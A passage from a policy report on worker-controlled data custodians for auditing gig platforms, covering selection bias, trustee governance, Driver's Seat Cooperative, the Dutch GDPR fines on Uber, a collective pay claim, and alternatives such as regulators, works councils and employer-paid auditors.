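Workers influence an audit when they decide whether to contribute their records, and the custodian can influence it again when deciding which of those records to release. According to the theory of data trusts, trustees will put members' interests first, even when this goes against their own. But an auditor needs all the relevant records, including those that hurt the members' case.

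### Loyalty and impartial evidence

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often Uber's software wrongly accuses drivers of fraud, and a custodian holds the files of 200 accused drivers. If 150 cheated and 50 did not, the software was wrong in 25% of these cases. But Uber's lawyers could use the cheats' files against them, so a loyal custodian has a reason to hold those files back. If it withholds 100 of the cheats' files, the auditor sees 50 cheats and 50 innocent drivers, and reports that the software was wrong half the time. A check for tampering would find nothing, because every file the auditor received is genuine.

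A sceptic could argue that the proposal only moves the evidence from one party with a stake in what it shows to another. One American policy expert interviewed for *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024) worried that advocacy groups would aggregate the data in a biased way. Another expected platforms to supply "a rosy picture that is inaccurate".

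A workers' custodian is not neutral, but the company can check its claims. When a custodian obtains copies of Uber's records, Uber keeps the originals and can produce any awkward cases the custodian leaves out. The custodian can also expose Uber's omissions, something drivers can rarely do without a custodian. This works only if the company answers with data. Uber disputed the Oxford study of its pay, apparently without publishing trip records that would let outsiders judge who was right.

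An auditor could make a partisan custodian's evidence more convincing by registering a plan before seeing the records, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. The plan would state the question, the period, the drivers to exclude and the method of calculation. Without one, an auditor can try many measures and publish the most striking. If 20 independent measures each have a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, the chance that at least one will do so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

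The pay audits do not appear to have had plans registered in advance. Both the Oxford team and Calacci and colleagues chose their questions in discussion with drivers and organisers, which was a sensible way to find out what mattered to them. A second audit with a registered plan and new records would be harder to dismiss.

The custodian's founding document could also require it to release either every record that fits the auditor's criteria or none, and to allow publication whatever the result. Members would accept these terms when they joined, so trustees who followed them would have a good defence against a charge of disloyalty. In the fraud example, the auditor would receive either all 200 files or a public refusal. The Swiss health cooperative MIDATA has fixed rules for reviewing projects, but each account holder can still refuse, so it cannot promise a complete set of records.

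It is harder to have the company replicate the findings. Uber could run the Oxford team's published code on the records of all its British drivers. But to check the result for the same 258 drivers, Uber would have to know who they were, and they might fear retaliation. A neutral body could solve this by asking Uber for the records of 2,000 drivers, with the 258 hidden among them, and comparing the two sets itself. None of the pay audits appears to have tried this.

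### The missing trustees

Independent trustees are the safeguard that data trust theory relies on most, and they are also the hardest to find in practice. In 2021 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) commissioned a survey of data trusts and similar projects from Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute. It drew 45 responses, 22 of them from people who were building or running such projects. The survey asked these practitioners which of six functions their projects performed:

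- giving people a place to pool data
- letting them set terms for its use
- negotiating with users on those terms
- appointing expert trustees
- binding the trustees with fiduciary duties
- guarding against misuse

Most projects had four or five of the six functions, and appointing trustees was clearly the least common. Seven practitioners said their projects had all six functions. After a closer look, the researchers ruled out six of the seven projects: two were not yet active, two only built technology for other people's trusts, one preferred not to call itself a data trust, and one had not given its name.

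The researchers did not count the last candidate, Worker Info Exchange, as a data trust because they could not establish that it had trustees or that anyone there owed members fiduciary duties. Worker Info Exchange, which later supplied the records for the Oxford study, agreed that it was not a data trust and said it was exploring whether it could become one.

GPAI's report on the project, also by Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, concludes that "a clear gap is emerging between theory and practice" in the role of trustees. *Creating real world data trusts*, a summary published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, also finds that the role needs further development. The survey was small, nearly three-quarters of the respondents worked in Europe, and some of these projects may have appointed trustees in the five years since.

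Some respondents thought that fiduciary duties were too demanding. Only one said they had considered how trust law might apply to their project. Another problem for a workers' custodian would be who appoints the trustees. The company will question the independence of trustees chosen by the union, and workers may wonder whether trustees chosen by a court or university are on their side. A board with one trustee from each source might satisfy both the company and the workers, though none of the projects in the survey had tested one.

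There are no working trustees whose loyalty could be compared with that of cooperative directors or managers bound by contract. The closest evidence comes from researchers who published some results that were awkward for the campaigns they were helping. Through FairFare, they found that Uber took a much smaller share of fares than drivers had estimated, and in the Shipt audit, they found that the new pay formula had raised average pay per order. In both cases, the researchers held the records and had academic reputations to protect. A custodian that depends on members' votes might have been more tempted to delay publishing such results.

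### What workers would share, and what they fear

A custodian also has to be loyal to members who want different things. Stein, Vizgirda and colleagues explored this in individual design sessions with 11 drivers and couriers in the UK and the US (*You are you and the app. There's nobody else*, 2023). They showed each participant the 15 categories of data that Uber gives drivers who request their file. The participants then acted as data stewards and decided who should see which data.

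The workers' answers varied widely. One British courier would have shared two of the 15 categories of information with union representatives and nothing with other workers. An American driver would have shared all 15, though some only with drivers outside his immediate area. The rest would typically share about a third of the categories with all workers, keep a third private and share the others only with certain groups, which could depend on friendship, ethnicity, location or type of vehicle. Almost everyone would share information about customers, such as cancellations and safety reports.

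Some preferences were incompatible. One participant wanted to share data only with local workers, and another only with workers elsewhere. Stein and colleagues conclude that workers need tools for building many small data institutions, as an alternative to handing control to a centralised trust. Small groups would suit people's preferences better but make audits harder, because each would hold too few records to show how the software treats the whole workforce.

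Those participants were making hypothetical choices, but *Gig2Gether* (2025) tested a working tool with people who drove for Uber, looked after pets through Rover or freelanced through Upwork. The researchers recruited 16 workers, 14 of whom used it for seven days. The tool let them record their income and expenses, and write short accounts of their work for other workers, policymakers or advocates.

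The 14 workers made 120 income entries, but one person made 41 of them. The workers also wrote 27 stories, and safety was the most common theme. According to the breakdown by audience, they showed 24 of the stories to policymakers and kept three for other workers.

One driver dropped out after the introductory session because he feared that taking part would break Uber's rules. Another wanted to know whether other drivers could see which city his trips were in, and called this "a very, very serious concern". A third avoided posting political stories because he couldn't do so anonymously. The researchers did not require drivers to provide Uber's own data files, although these would have been the most reliable way to verify them, because they did not want to put anyone at risk of deactivation.

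The trial's numbers make it look like stronger evidence about pooling records than it is. Participants could earn up to $200, including $15 for each day they added an entry or a story. The page for comparing workers' earnings did not yet contain real data, and nobody had to vote on an outsider's request. The trial shows that some workers will record their work for a week if paid, and that most of those who do will tell policymakers about it.

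Automatic collection would take less effort than uploading records by hand, and it was popular in the workshops with 14 workers that *Supporting Gig Worker Needs* describes. One Uber driver warned that people who upload their own records might include only their good weeks or only their bad ones. Other participants worried that a data-sharing service would keep changing its terms, or that their location might reach a former client who had caused trouble. One wanted to be able to revoke access later.

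### New workers, experienced workers and pay changes

Competition explains many of the conflicts over sharing. Knowing when and where work pays best is valuable mainly because other people don't know it. An American courier in the design sessions said that if every driver had the data, it would be "infinitely harder" to exploit his own knowledge of the pay formula. A British courier pointed out that if everyone starts working at the peak time, it soon stops being the peak. Others wanted to share the same information to help new drivers.

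The participants also disagreed about how seniority should affect access to the data. One wanted experienced workers to have more access than newcomers, and another wanted the reverse. Both positions are reasonable, because experienced workers may be better at interpreting the data but already have an advantage that more data would increase.

A custodian that only supports audits can avoid much of this conflict, because an auditor can study last year's pay without advising drivers where to work. The custodian could withhold recent records from members for several months and publish only averages. But tips on earning more are one of the best reasons for a busy driver to join, so an audit-only custodian might find it harder to recruit members.

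Pay changes create a different conflict, because they may raise some of the custodian's members' pay and cut others'. At Shipt, about 41% of the 140 workers in the audit earned less under the new formula than they would have under the old one. If these workers had formed a cooperative and each had voted for the formula that paid them more, a demand to restore the old one would have failed by about 83 votes to 57. Most of the long-standing Uber drivers in the Oxford study earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, so a similar demand there would probably have passed.

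Both groups can still benefit from an audit that shows how the formula works. They disagree about the remedy, which the custodian could leave to unions and other campaigners. But the custodian would need to protect minorities among its members when it chooses what to audit. For example, it could let any 10% of members commission one audit a year, so that a majority who gained from a pay change could not block an investigation into who lost.

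### Union control or separate membership

A union already has members, organisers and a reason to want the evidence. Organisers at the Colorado union that worked on FairFare told Calacci and colleagues that the results influenced the wording and passage of a state transparency law, Senate Bill 24-75. A new organisation with no members would have struggled to have as much influence.

The union's stake in the outcome is also the main argument against giving it control of the records. An audit might show that a pay deal the union negotiated left some members worse off. The union's leaders would then have to decide whether to release evidence against themselves. Drivers who distrust the union might also decline to share their data, which would make the records less representative.

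The workers in the design sessions disagreed about unions. Some thought unions lacked the money and speed to run data systems for platforms that change constantly. Others saw them as natural moderators, or as representatives who could make decisions for them. *Gig2Gether* cites an earlier warning that new data tools can burden union staff. The researchers suggest that universities could maintain the software while unions and workers use the results.

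A separate membership organisation could serve both union members and non-members, but workers may not want to run one. Participants in the four workshops had opinions about who should see their data but showed no active interest in owning the system. Two of the policy experts doubted that workers would have time to develop and maintain it. One expert worried that universities might abandon the system when the research project ended.

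One expert proposed a compromise in which advocacy groups would supply the infrastructure and a company governed largely by gig workers would control the data. The union would have a role but no veto. This would work only if enough workers joined the board and stayed long enough to understand its decisions.

### Whether members can discipline a custodian by leaving

A driver who leaves the only custodian in the city loses access to its audits and may gain nothing in return, so easy exit may not make that custodian serve its members better, as it is supposed to.

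Past records further weaken members' threat to leave. If a tenth of a custodian's members leave in protest, it loses about a tenth of its future records. But an auditor may already have used the leavers' old records, and nobody can take back a published average or a copy already passed on. Even if the custodian deletes everything the leavers contributed, it keeps about nine-tenths of its archive.

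Members' threat to leave is stronger against a custodian that sells current data. A city that buys traffic information wants to know where drivers went this month, so the data would quickly lose value if many drivers left. Audits most need custodians that hold old pay records, but such a custodian could lose most of its active members and still have a useful archive, so the option to leave protects its members least.

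These studies provide little evidence of workers leaving because they disliked how someone used their data. In the Gig2Gether trial, the driver who left over data-sharing did so because they feared Uber. Where the threat of leaving gives members little influence over the custodian, they need other ways to control it, such as a log of every release, the power to remove directors and a complaints body outside the organisation.

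### Driver's Seat Cooperative

Driver's Seat is the most fully documented attempt to fund a workers' data cooperative by selling data. It was founded in 2019 and registered in Colorado as a for-profit cooperative. Hays Witt, a co-founder and later its chief executive, had a background in labour organising.

The cooperative's free app recorded drivers' working time, mileage and pay by connecting to their accounts with ride-hailing and delivery companies. It showed drivers which company was paying best in the area at the start of a shift, and their earnings and trends at the end of the day. Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* explains that the app also compared each driver's results with other drivers' results, which no driver could have done alone.

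Orchi reports in *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands* that the number of Driver's Seat users rose from 2,000 in September 2021 to more than 5,000 in December 2022. The app was available in over 30 American cities and had tracked more than 5 million trips. Users reported an average income gain of 13%. The article comes from the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the cooperative, and mentions no comparison group for the income gain. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of other drivers, since moving to a busier area does not create more passengers.

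Users could become members of the cooperative, which made them eligible for a share of any profits and for election to the board.

Driver's Seat got its income from cities and states. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that it sold local governments access to aggregate data and analysis. According to Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, these sales were its only source of revenue in 2021, apparently not counting grants and investment. Driver's Seat had also planned to charge membership fees. The Rockefeller Foundation gave it an early grant, and later supporters included the Ford Foundation, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network, Impact America Fund and the DRK Foundation.

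This business model created a possible conflict of interest. The DRK Foundation describes the data as useful to governments for planning, making policy and enforcing it. Drivers might welcome a new rest area but object if their pooled data helped a city fine them for stopping in the wrong place. A worker-majority board could refuse to sell data for that purpose, but the cooperative would lose income it needed. There seems to be no public record of the board facing this choice.

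Driver's Seat appears to have been in difficulty by March 2024, when its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory was last updated. The entry lists its stage of development as "Reflection and introspection" and its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. It describes the cooperative's achievements in the past tense. It lists ten members and ten workers, so the membership figure may cover only staff. If it covers the whole cooperative, very few of the 5,000 users were members at that point. The entry also lists eight years of operation, which does not match the cooperative's founding in 2019.

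Driver's Seat does not seem to have announced a closure, so it is unclear whether it has formally closed, or why. The two challenges in the directory plausibly explain its difficulties. Commercial apps such as Gridwise also track drivers' work, and they don't have to pay for elections or a members' board. Cities are a small group of customers, and their budgets change every year.

It is also unclear what happened to the records of 5 million trips. A custodian's founding document should either name a successor that owes members the same duties or set a date for deleting the records. Otherwise the records could be sold when the organisation runs out of money.

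### Who pays for a custodian

Few of the projects in GPAI's survey could support themselves. Most relied on philanthropy, public funding or private investment, and only a quarter reported earned income such as fees or data sales. Half had 1,000 members or fewer, and 80% were less than five years old or had not yet started operating.

A non-profit such as Worker Info Exchange would normally rely on grants and donations, so it does not have to find customers for drivers' data. But funders can change their priorities, and the legal disputes that produce the best records can last for years. The drivers' union used crowdfunding for its court case in Amsterdam. Calacci and colleagues built FairFare after winning a research grant and were still maintaining it when they published their results.

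Each source of money has its own risk:

| Source | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data sales | Driver's Seat | The custodian collects what customers want instead of what an audit needs |
| Grants | FairFare | The work stops when the grant ends |
| Members' payments | MIDATA, whose members each buy a share | The lowest-paid workers stay out, which makes the records less representative |
| Union budget | None of the custodians here | The union delays results that embarrass it |

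Funding from the company being audited would create the most obvious conflict of interest. A compulsory levy on all platforms, collected by a regulator, would weaken the link between payment and influence, but it would need legislation.

The studies of these projects do not give a custodian's running costs, so this estimate uses assumed figures. A custodian that employs an organiser, a data engineer and a lawyer at $80,000 a year each, and spends another $60,000 a year on secure storage, insurance and administration, would cost $300,000 a year to run. With 258 members, as in the Oxford study, that is about $1,160 a year per member. With 5,000 members it is $60 a year each, or $5 a month, if the larger membership needs no extra staff.

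Paying workers to enter data by hand would cost far more. At Gig2Gether's rate of $15 a day, paying 258 drivers would cost about $1.4 million a year, so a custodian with hundreds of members would have to collect most records automatically.

Running a whole business is riskier still. The Drivers Cooperative in New York, a ride-hailing company owned by its drivers, has much higher costs than a data custodian. Axios reported that it had raised only about $300,000 by June 2021, mostly as debt. In The Workers Lab's *Innovator Update*, one of the cooperative's organisers recalls personally guaranteeing a $400,000 credit line to cover payroll. *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* (Khafagy, 2024) describes mismanagement, broken promises and internal power struggles at the cooperative. Driver ownership did not prevent these problems, and a data custodian that depended on one founder's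 credit would be vulnerable to them too.

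## Enforcement and other possible holders of the evidence

A custodian can show that a platform underpaid its drivers, but it can't order the platform to pay them back. A court or regulator might order repayment, a strong union might bargain for it, and legislators can change the rules for the future. Workers' evidence has so far contributed to a very large Dutch fine, a collective lawsuit in Amsterdam and a Colorado law.

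### The Dutch fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

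The case began in France with Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019. He told Swissinfo, in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, that he repeatedly asked Uber for all the data it held on him, and that Uber refused or sent only part of it. After he and his union organised protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him without explanation, and he suspected an algorithm had made the decision. PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers obtain their data, joined the drivers' investigation.

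The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on 12 June 2020. It acted for 21 drivers at first, and another 151 joined later, according to *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. Official summaries of the 2026 fine count 171 drivers. The CNIL passed the case to the AP because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

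The French drivers' complaints led to three fines:

| Date of decision | Fine | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Uber made it hard for drivers to request their data and understand the replies |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards |
| 17 August 2026 | €824.99 million | Software deactivated accounts by itself, and Uber told drivers too little about this |

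The largest fine concerns Uber's deactivation of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Its software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

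The AP found that Uber had broken the GDPR rules that ban fully automated decisions with serious effects and those that require informing people about such decisions. The European Data Protection Board notes that Uber has since stopped both violations.

The AP could have fined Uber up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, gives that turnover as about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum fine was therefore about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that.

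Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) quotes it as saying that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber also says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, undercounts the drivers affected. The AP has not published its own count.

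According to Sterling, Uber also disputed a central fact, saying it had never automated a permanent deactivation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* does so, which would imply that it once did. The difference may only come from a reporter's paraphrase. Uber's internal records of who approved each deactivation could show whether any were automated.

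### What the drivers proved and what the regulator had to find

The drivers' own files were important evidence for the €10 million fine. The AP examined the replies Uber had sent to the complainants. These were CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with a comma between values. In France and the Netherlands, where people use the comma as a decimal mark, a spreadsheet program may not split the lines into columns. Uber hadn't explained how to fix this, and its guide to the data was only in English. The AP also found that the form for requesting data took too many steps to reach in the drivers' app, where it was under headings such as "Legal concerns".

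A custodian could have collected almost all of this evidence by comparing its members' replies.

The €290 million fine relied on documents that drivers could not have obtained through access requests. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024) cites Uber's answers to formal information requests, including a contract that divides responsibility for drivers' data between its Dutch and American companies.

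The public summaries of the 2026 decision don't link each finding to its evidence. PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) credits the association's research with revealing that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or any chance to appeal. The CNIL says it worked with the AP on the checks and on analysing the evidence. A driver can prove that an account closed at 3 a.m. without explanation, but not that nobody at Uber looked at the case first. So the drivers probably raised the suspicion and supplied individual cases, while the regulators used their legal powers to establish that no human had been involved.

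Drivers have occasionally proved in court that a company's human review of its decisions was only symbolic. In the 2023 Amsterdam appeal, Uber argued that staff had reviewed its dismissals of drivers, but the judges found that the reviews were "no more than a symbolic act", according to Eurofound. The case took years of litigation and involved only a handful of drivers.

The fine also shows that a body that can punish a company may do little for the workers who complained. The money goes to the Dutch state. More than six years passed between the complaint and the decision, and Uber had changed its practice by then. The investigation may have prompted that change, though Uber has not said so.

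Even the earlier finding about access to data did not immediately give the drivers their data. According to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), they would have to wait until Uber's appeal was resolved. Many wanted the data for cases in French labour courts, where they were arguing that they were Uber's employees.

### The collective claim over algorithmic pay

In a separate case, the Dutch foundation Worker Info Exchange International is suing Uber for compensation over dynamic pricing, which it calls "dynamic pay". ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) reports that the foundation sent Uber a formal warning letter in November 2025. The foundation had filed the claim at the Amsterdam District Court by early September 2026.

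According to its claim page, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Worker Info Exchange International is asking the court to rule that Uber's pay system breaks the GDPR's rules on fairness and transparency. It wants the court to make Uber pay drivers fairly and show how it calculates their pay. The foundation also seeks compensation for Uber's use of drivers' data to train its algorithms and for the transfers of data to the United States. The claim over the transfers builds on the AP's €290 million fine, so it could be weakened if Uber wins its appeal.

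The claim relates to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (2026). To estimate their losses, the foundation commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera, which used data from British and Dutch drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* gives the results:

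| Drivers affected by dynamic pay | Average loss of income per year | Fall in real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK, since 2021 | £5,300 | £3.44 |
| Netherlands, since 2022 | €7,500 | €7.15 |

The British figure is close to the £3.14 fall that the Oxford team found when it counted waiting time as work. Both figures may rely partly on records from drivers who signed up with Worker Info Exchange, so they may not independently confirm each other. The court will also need to know how much of the fall was due to dynamic pricing, which the Oxford team could not establish.

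If 100,000 British drivers were affected and Oxera overestimated their average loss by £500 a year, the claim would be £50 million too high for each year. The best check would be a random sample from Uber's own records, which a court is better placed to obtain than a custodian.

Drivers also say that the algorithm learns how little each of them will accept, and that it has offered the same job to different drivers at different rates. Uber denies that it adjusts the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour, including the driver's history of accepting and rejecting trips. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2023 that Uber could get better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or behaviour. His remark was about which drivers get which trips, so it does not by itself contradict Uber's denial about pay.

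Two drivers parked next to each other could record simultaneous offers for the same trip. A difference in pay would show that something about the driver, the car or the timing affected the offer. A court would need the inputs to Uber's pricing software to show that the driver's past behaviour affected it. The Platform Work Directive requires that courts be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, even confidential evidence, in cases about the rights it grants.

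The claim is still at an early stage. Before a Dutch court considers whether Uber broke the law, it must look at the foundation's governance and funding to decide whether the foundation is fit to represent the drivers.

Both are unusual for a data trust. WIE International's *Participation Agreement* names Innsworth Capital as the outside funder. If the claim succeeds, Innsworth recovers its costs and receives a success fee of up to 25% of each driver's compensation, or 22.5% for union members. The foundation will ask the court to order Uber to pay both. If the court refuses, a driver with €7,500 in compensation could lose up to €1,875 to the success fee, plus a share of the costs. Drivers pay nothing if the claim fails.

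The foundation alone decides the strategy, in what it considers the drivers' best interest, and can decide whether a settlement binds a participant. A driver can leave at any time, but one who leaves after the foundation has filed the case may still owe the fee on any compensation. Drivers also agree not to hold the foundation liable except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Trustees would normally have stricter duties, but it is hard to see who else would pay for years of litigation against a company of Uber's size.

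TaxiPoint's *Uber’s €825m ‘robo-firing’ fine signals next gig economy battle, DRA warns* reports that Drivers Representation & Advocacy (DRA), a British group, is preparing its own case with PersonalData.IO. The foundation's agreement excludes drivers who have joined other litigation over the same losses, so drivers may soon have to choose between the claims, and each group could end up with only part of the evidence. DRA promises to collect drivers' data only with explicit consent and for the stated legal purpose, which protects drivers but may also prevent their records from being reused in another audit.

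### Colorado's transparency law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, which the FairFare results helped organisers promote, became law in June 2024. It requires ride-hailing companies to show the driver how much the passenger paid for each ride and how much of that the driver received. Passengers get similar information. Companies must also tell drivers what could lead to an account being deactivated, and give them a way to contest a deactivation.

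Under the law, drivers routinely see the take rate, which FairFare had to extract from pay accounts. A Colorado custodian could now build a dataset of take rates from its members' receipts, without asking Uber or an intermediary such as Argyle for the data.

But the law does not limit Uber's share. If Uber keeps 60% of a fare, it complies by disclosing that share. Drivers can turn down more trips, complain publicly or lobby for a cap, and passengers may tip more when they see the split. Another audit would be needed to find out whether any of this has raised pay.

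### A regulator that collects every trip

New York City has gone further than Colorado, because its Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) collects the evidence and sets a minimum pay rate. Uber and Lyft need a TLC licence to operate and must report every trip.

The TLC publishes around 20 million of these trips a month, usually a couple of months after they take place. Each row contains the time, the distance, the pick-up and drop-off zones, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. Anyone can calculate the platform's share on every trip without recruiting drivers. But the public file has no driver codes, so outsiders cannot use it to follow a driver's earnings through a week or to compare women with men.

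In 2018 the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich used the TLC's records to design a minimum pay standard, and found that 85% of drivers earned less than it would guarantee. The rule took effect in February 2019. Its original formula for an ordinary trip was

minimum pay = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' working time that they spend with passengers, and the TLC initially set it at 58%. The minimum pay for a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip was therefore $23.00. At a utilisation rate of 53%, the minimum would be $25.17. The formula divides by the utilisation rate, so a lower rate raises pay to compensate drivers for longer waits.

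This formula gave the companies a reason to keep idle drivers off their apps. In 2024 Uber and Lyft locked many New York drivers out at quiet times. A driver waiting in the car to get back in was not counted as available, so the wait did not lower the utilisation rate. The TLC restricted lockouts in 2025.

The lockouts show both the strength and the weakness of a regulator's dataset. The TLC could rewrite the rule, which no custodian could do. But the dataset contains what the TLC has told companies to report, and a company can change its behaviour in ways the reports do not capture. The trip records also do not show how software chose a driver for each job.

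### Works councils and experts

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in their workplace. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which covers most management software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

This lets German works councils demand changes before the software affects anyone, which a custodian cannot do. A council at a warehouse could insist, for example, that the software never triggers a warning by itself and that the employer keeps its logs for a year.

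Councils also have a right to the information they need, and can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer can no longer argue that the council doesn't need one, but the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

The Platform Work Directive similarly lets representatives of platform workers choose an expert to help them examine new automated systems or major changes to existing ones. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Only representatives of workers with an employment relationship have this right, so a self-employed courier may have no one who can use it.

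Coverage is also a problem in Germany, where fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a works council. Larger workplaces are much more likely to have one. A council sees only its own employer's use of the software. If a vendor sells the same program to 50 warehouses, each council may find the same fault separately, and its duty to keep business secrets can prevent it from warning the others.

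### Auditors paid by the employer

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on auditors instead of workers' representatives. Since July 2023, the city has allowed employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law doesn't cover software that assigns shifts, sets pay or suspends accounts, but it is a real-world test of a market in which companies pay for the audits.

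The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's ratio is 0.6 (0.30 / 0.50). The law requires the employer to publish this number but does not set a minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.2 could comply. Other discrimination laws would still apply.

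*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law or has no such tool.

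The city has not done much better. An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 reviewed 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already checked. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. The agency mostly relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. Few applicants would know enough to complain, since they would have learned about the tool from the missing notice.

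The law bars auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but eligible auditors still depend on their clients for data and future work. In another study of the law, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and found that auditors struggled to get data and that there was no agreement on who counted as a legitimate auditor. An employer can also commission an audit, dislike the result and stop using the tool without publishing anything. That may be good for future applicants, but applicants the tool has already rejected will never learn what the audit found.

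### A body that receives logs by law

A law could require companies to send their logs to an independent depository as they create them. No country appears to have done this for software that manages workers, but American financial regulation offers a model.

After the stock market briefly crashed in May 2010, US regulators ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges must report to it every order for shares and options, including those later changed or cancelled, normally by the next morning. Regulators can then reconstruct who tried to trade and in what sequence.

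A workplace version of the depository would record job offers that nobody accepted and candidates the software passed over. Workers' own files and New York's trip data lack both. If a company deleted its own copy, the depository would still have one.

The financial system also shows what might go wrong. It costs roughly $200 million a year, and the industry has fought in court over who should pay. Critics warned that a single database of everyone's trades would attract hackers, and in 2025 regulators stopped requiring firms to report customers' names and addresses. A log of every courier's movements would be at least as sensitive. A much smaller depository could hold sealed hashes of all logs and request full records only for random samples or disputes, but companies would then have to keep those records.

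### How the holders compare

The ratings below are this reference's own judgement. They assume that each arrangement works roughly as its designers intended.

| Holder | Completeness | Independence from the company | Speed | Who pays | Workers' control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker custodian | Members' records only | High, though the company supplies most records | Months or years if the company resists | Members, funders or data customers | High if members can replace its leaders |
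| Regulator with all trips | Every trip, but only the required fields | High | A few months once reporting has begun | The public or licence holders | Low, through politics and consultation |
| Works council with an expert | One employer's system, sometimes including its rules | Fairly high, but members work for the employer | Can act before the software is in use | The employer | High for employees who elect a council |
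| Auditor paid by the employer | What the employer or vendor provides | Low | About once a year | The employer or vendor | None |
| Depository with a legal right to logs | Potentially every recorded decision | High if the industry does not run it | Potentially daily | The public or a levy on companies | None unless the law gives workers a role |

Workers control the worker custodian and can start one without waiting for a new law, though some other holders do better on completeness or speed. It would be a poor substitute for the TLC in New York, but most cities have no similar agency.

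### Combining a custodian with other holders

A custodian in New York could compare its members' receipts with the TLC's full dataset. If its members earned an average of $19 a trip last March and the official average for comparable trips was $21, the custodian would know that its sample understated typical pay by $2 a trip. This would largely solve the problem of selection bias for pay per trip. The custodian could also search the official data for its members' trips and report any that were missing, which would give the TLC a check on what companies report. Members' phones could also record lockouts, which don't appear in a table of completed trips. The comparison would not show how the software ranked drivers, and only a city with a similar reporting rule could copy it.

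Where the regulator has powers but no dataset, a custodian can help it decide where to look. The French drivers' complaint did this, though only 172 people took part. With records from several thousand drivers, a custodian could tell a regulator that accounts tend to close within seconds of a certain type of complaint, and give it a list of cases to request from the company. The regulator could then find out whether anyone had reviewed those cases. The custodian's biggest limitation is that it can't see internal records, and the regulator can obtain them, but it may decline the case or take six years over it. Drivers who need compensation would still have to sue.

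A custodian and a works council could help each other in warehouses and offices. The council can obtain the system's rules and refuse to approve it, and the custodian can compare how the same vendor's software behaves at different employers. If the councils at five warehouses shared only anonymous totals, the custodian might notice that the software issues three times as many warnings at one warehouse as at the others. The council there could then demand an explanation. This requires a works council at each site and confidentiality rules that allow it to share even totals. Since the evidence for custodians comes from ride-hailing and delivery, nobody knows how readily warehouse workers would join one.

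Audits that employers pay for would be more credible if employers had less control over them. A regulator could assign the auditor and collect the fee, while the custodian supplied test cases the employer had not seen. The auditor would then have less reason to please the employer and some evidence from outside the employer's files. But the auditor might still depend on a vendor for the underlying data, and an unfavourable report would change nothing unless the law set a standard the employer had to meet.

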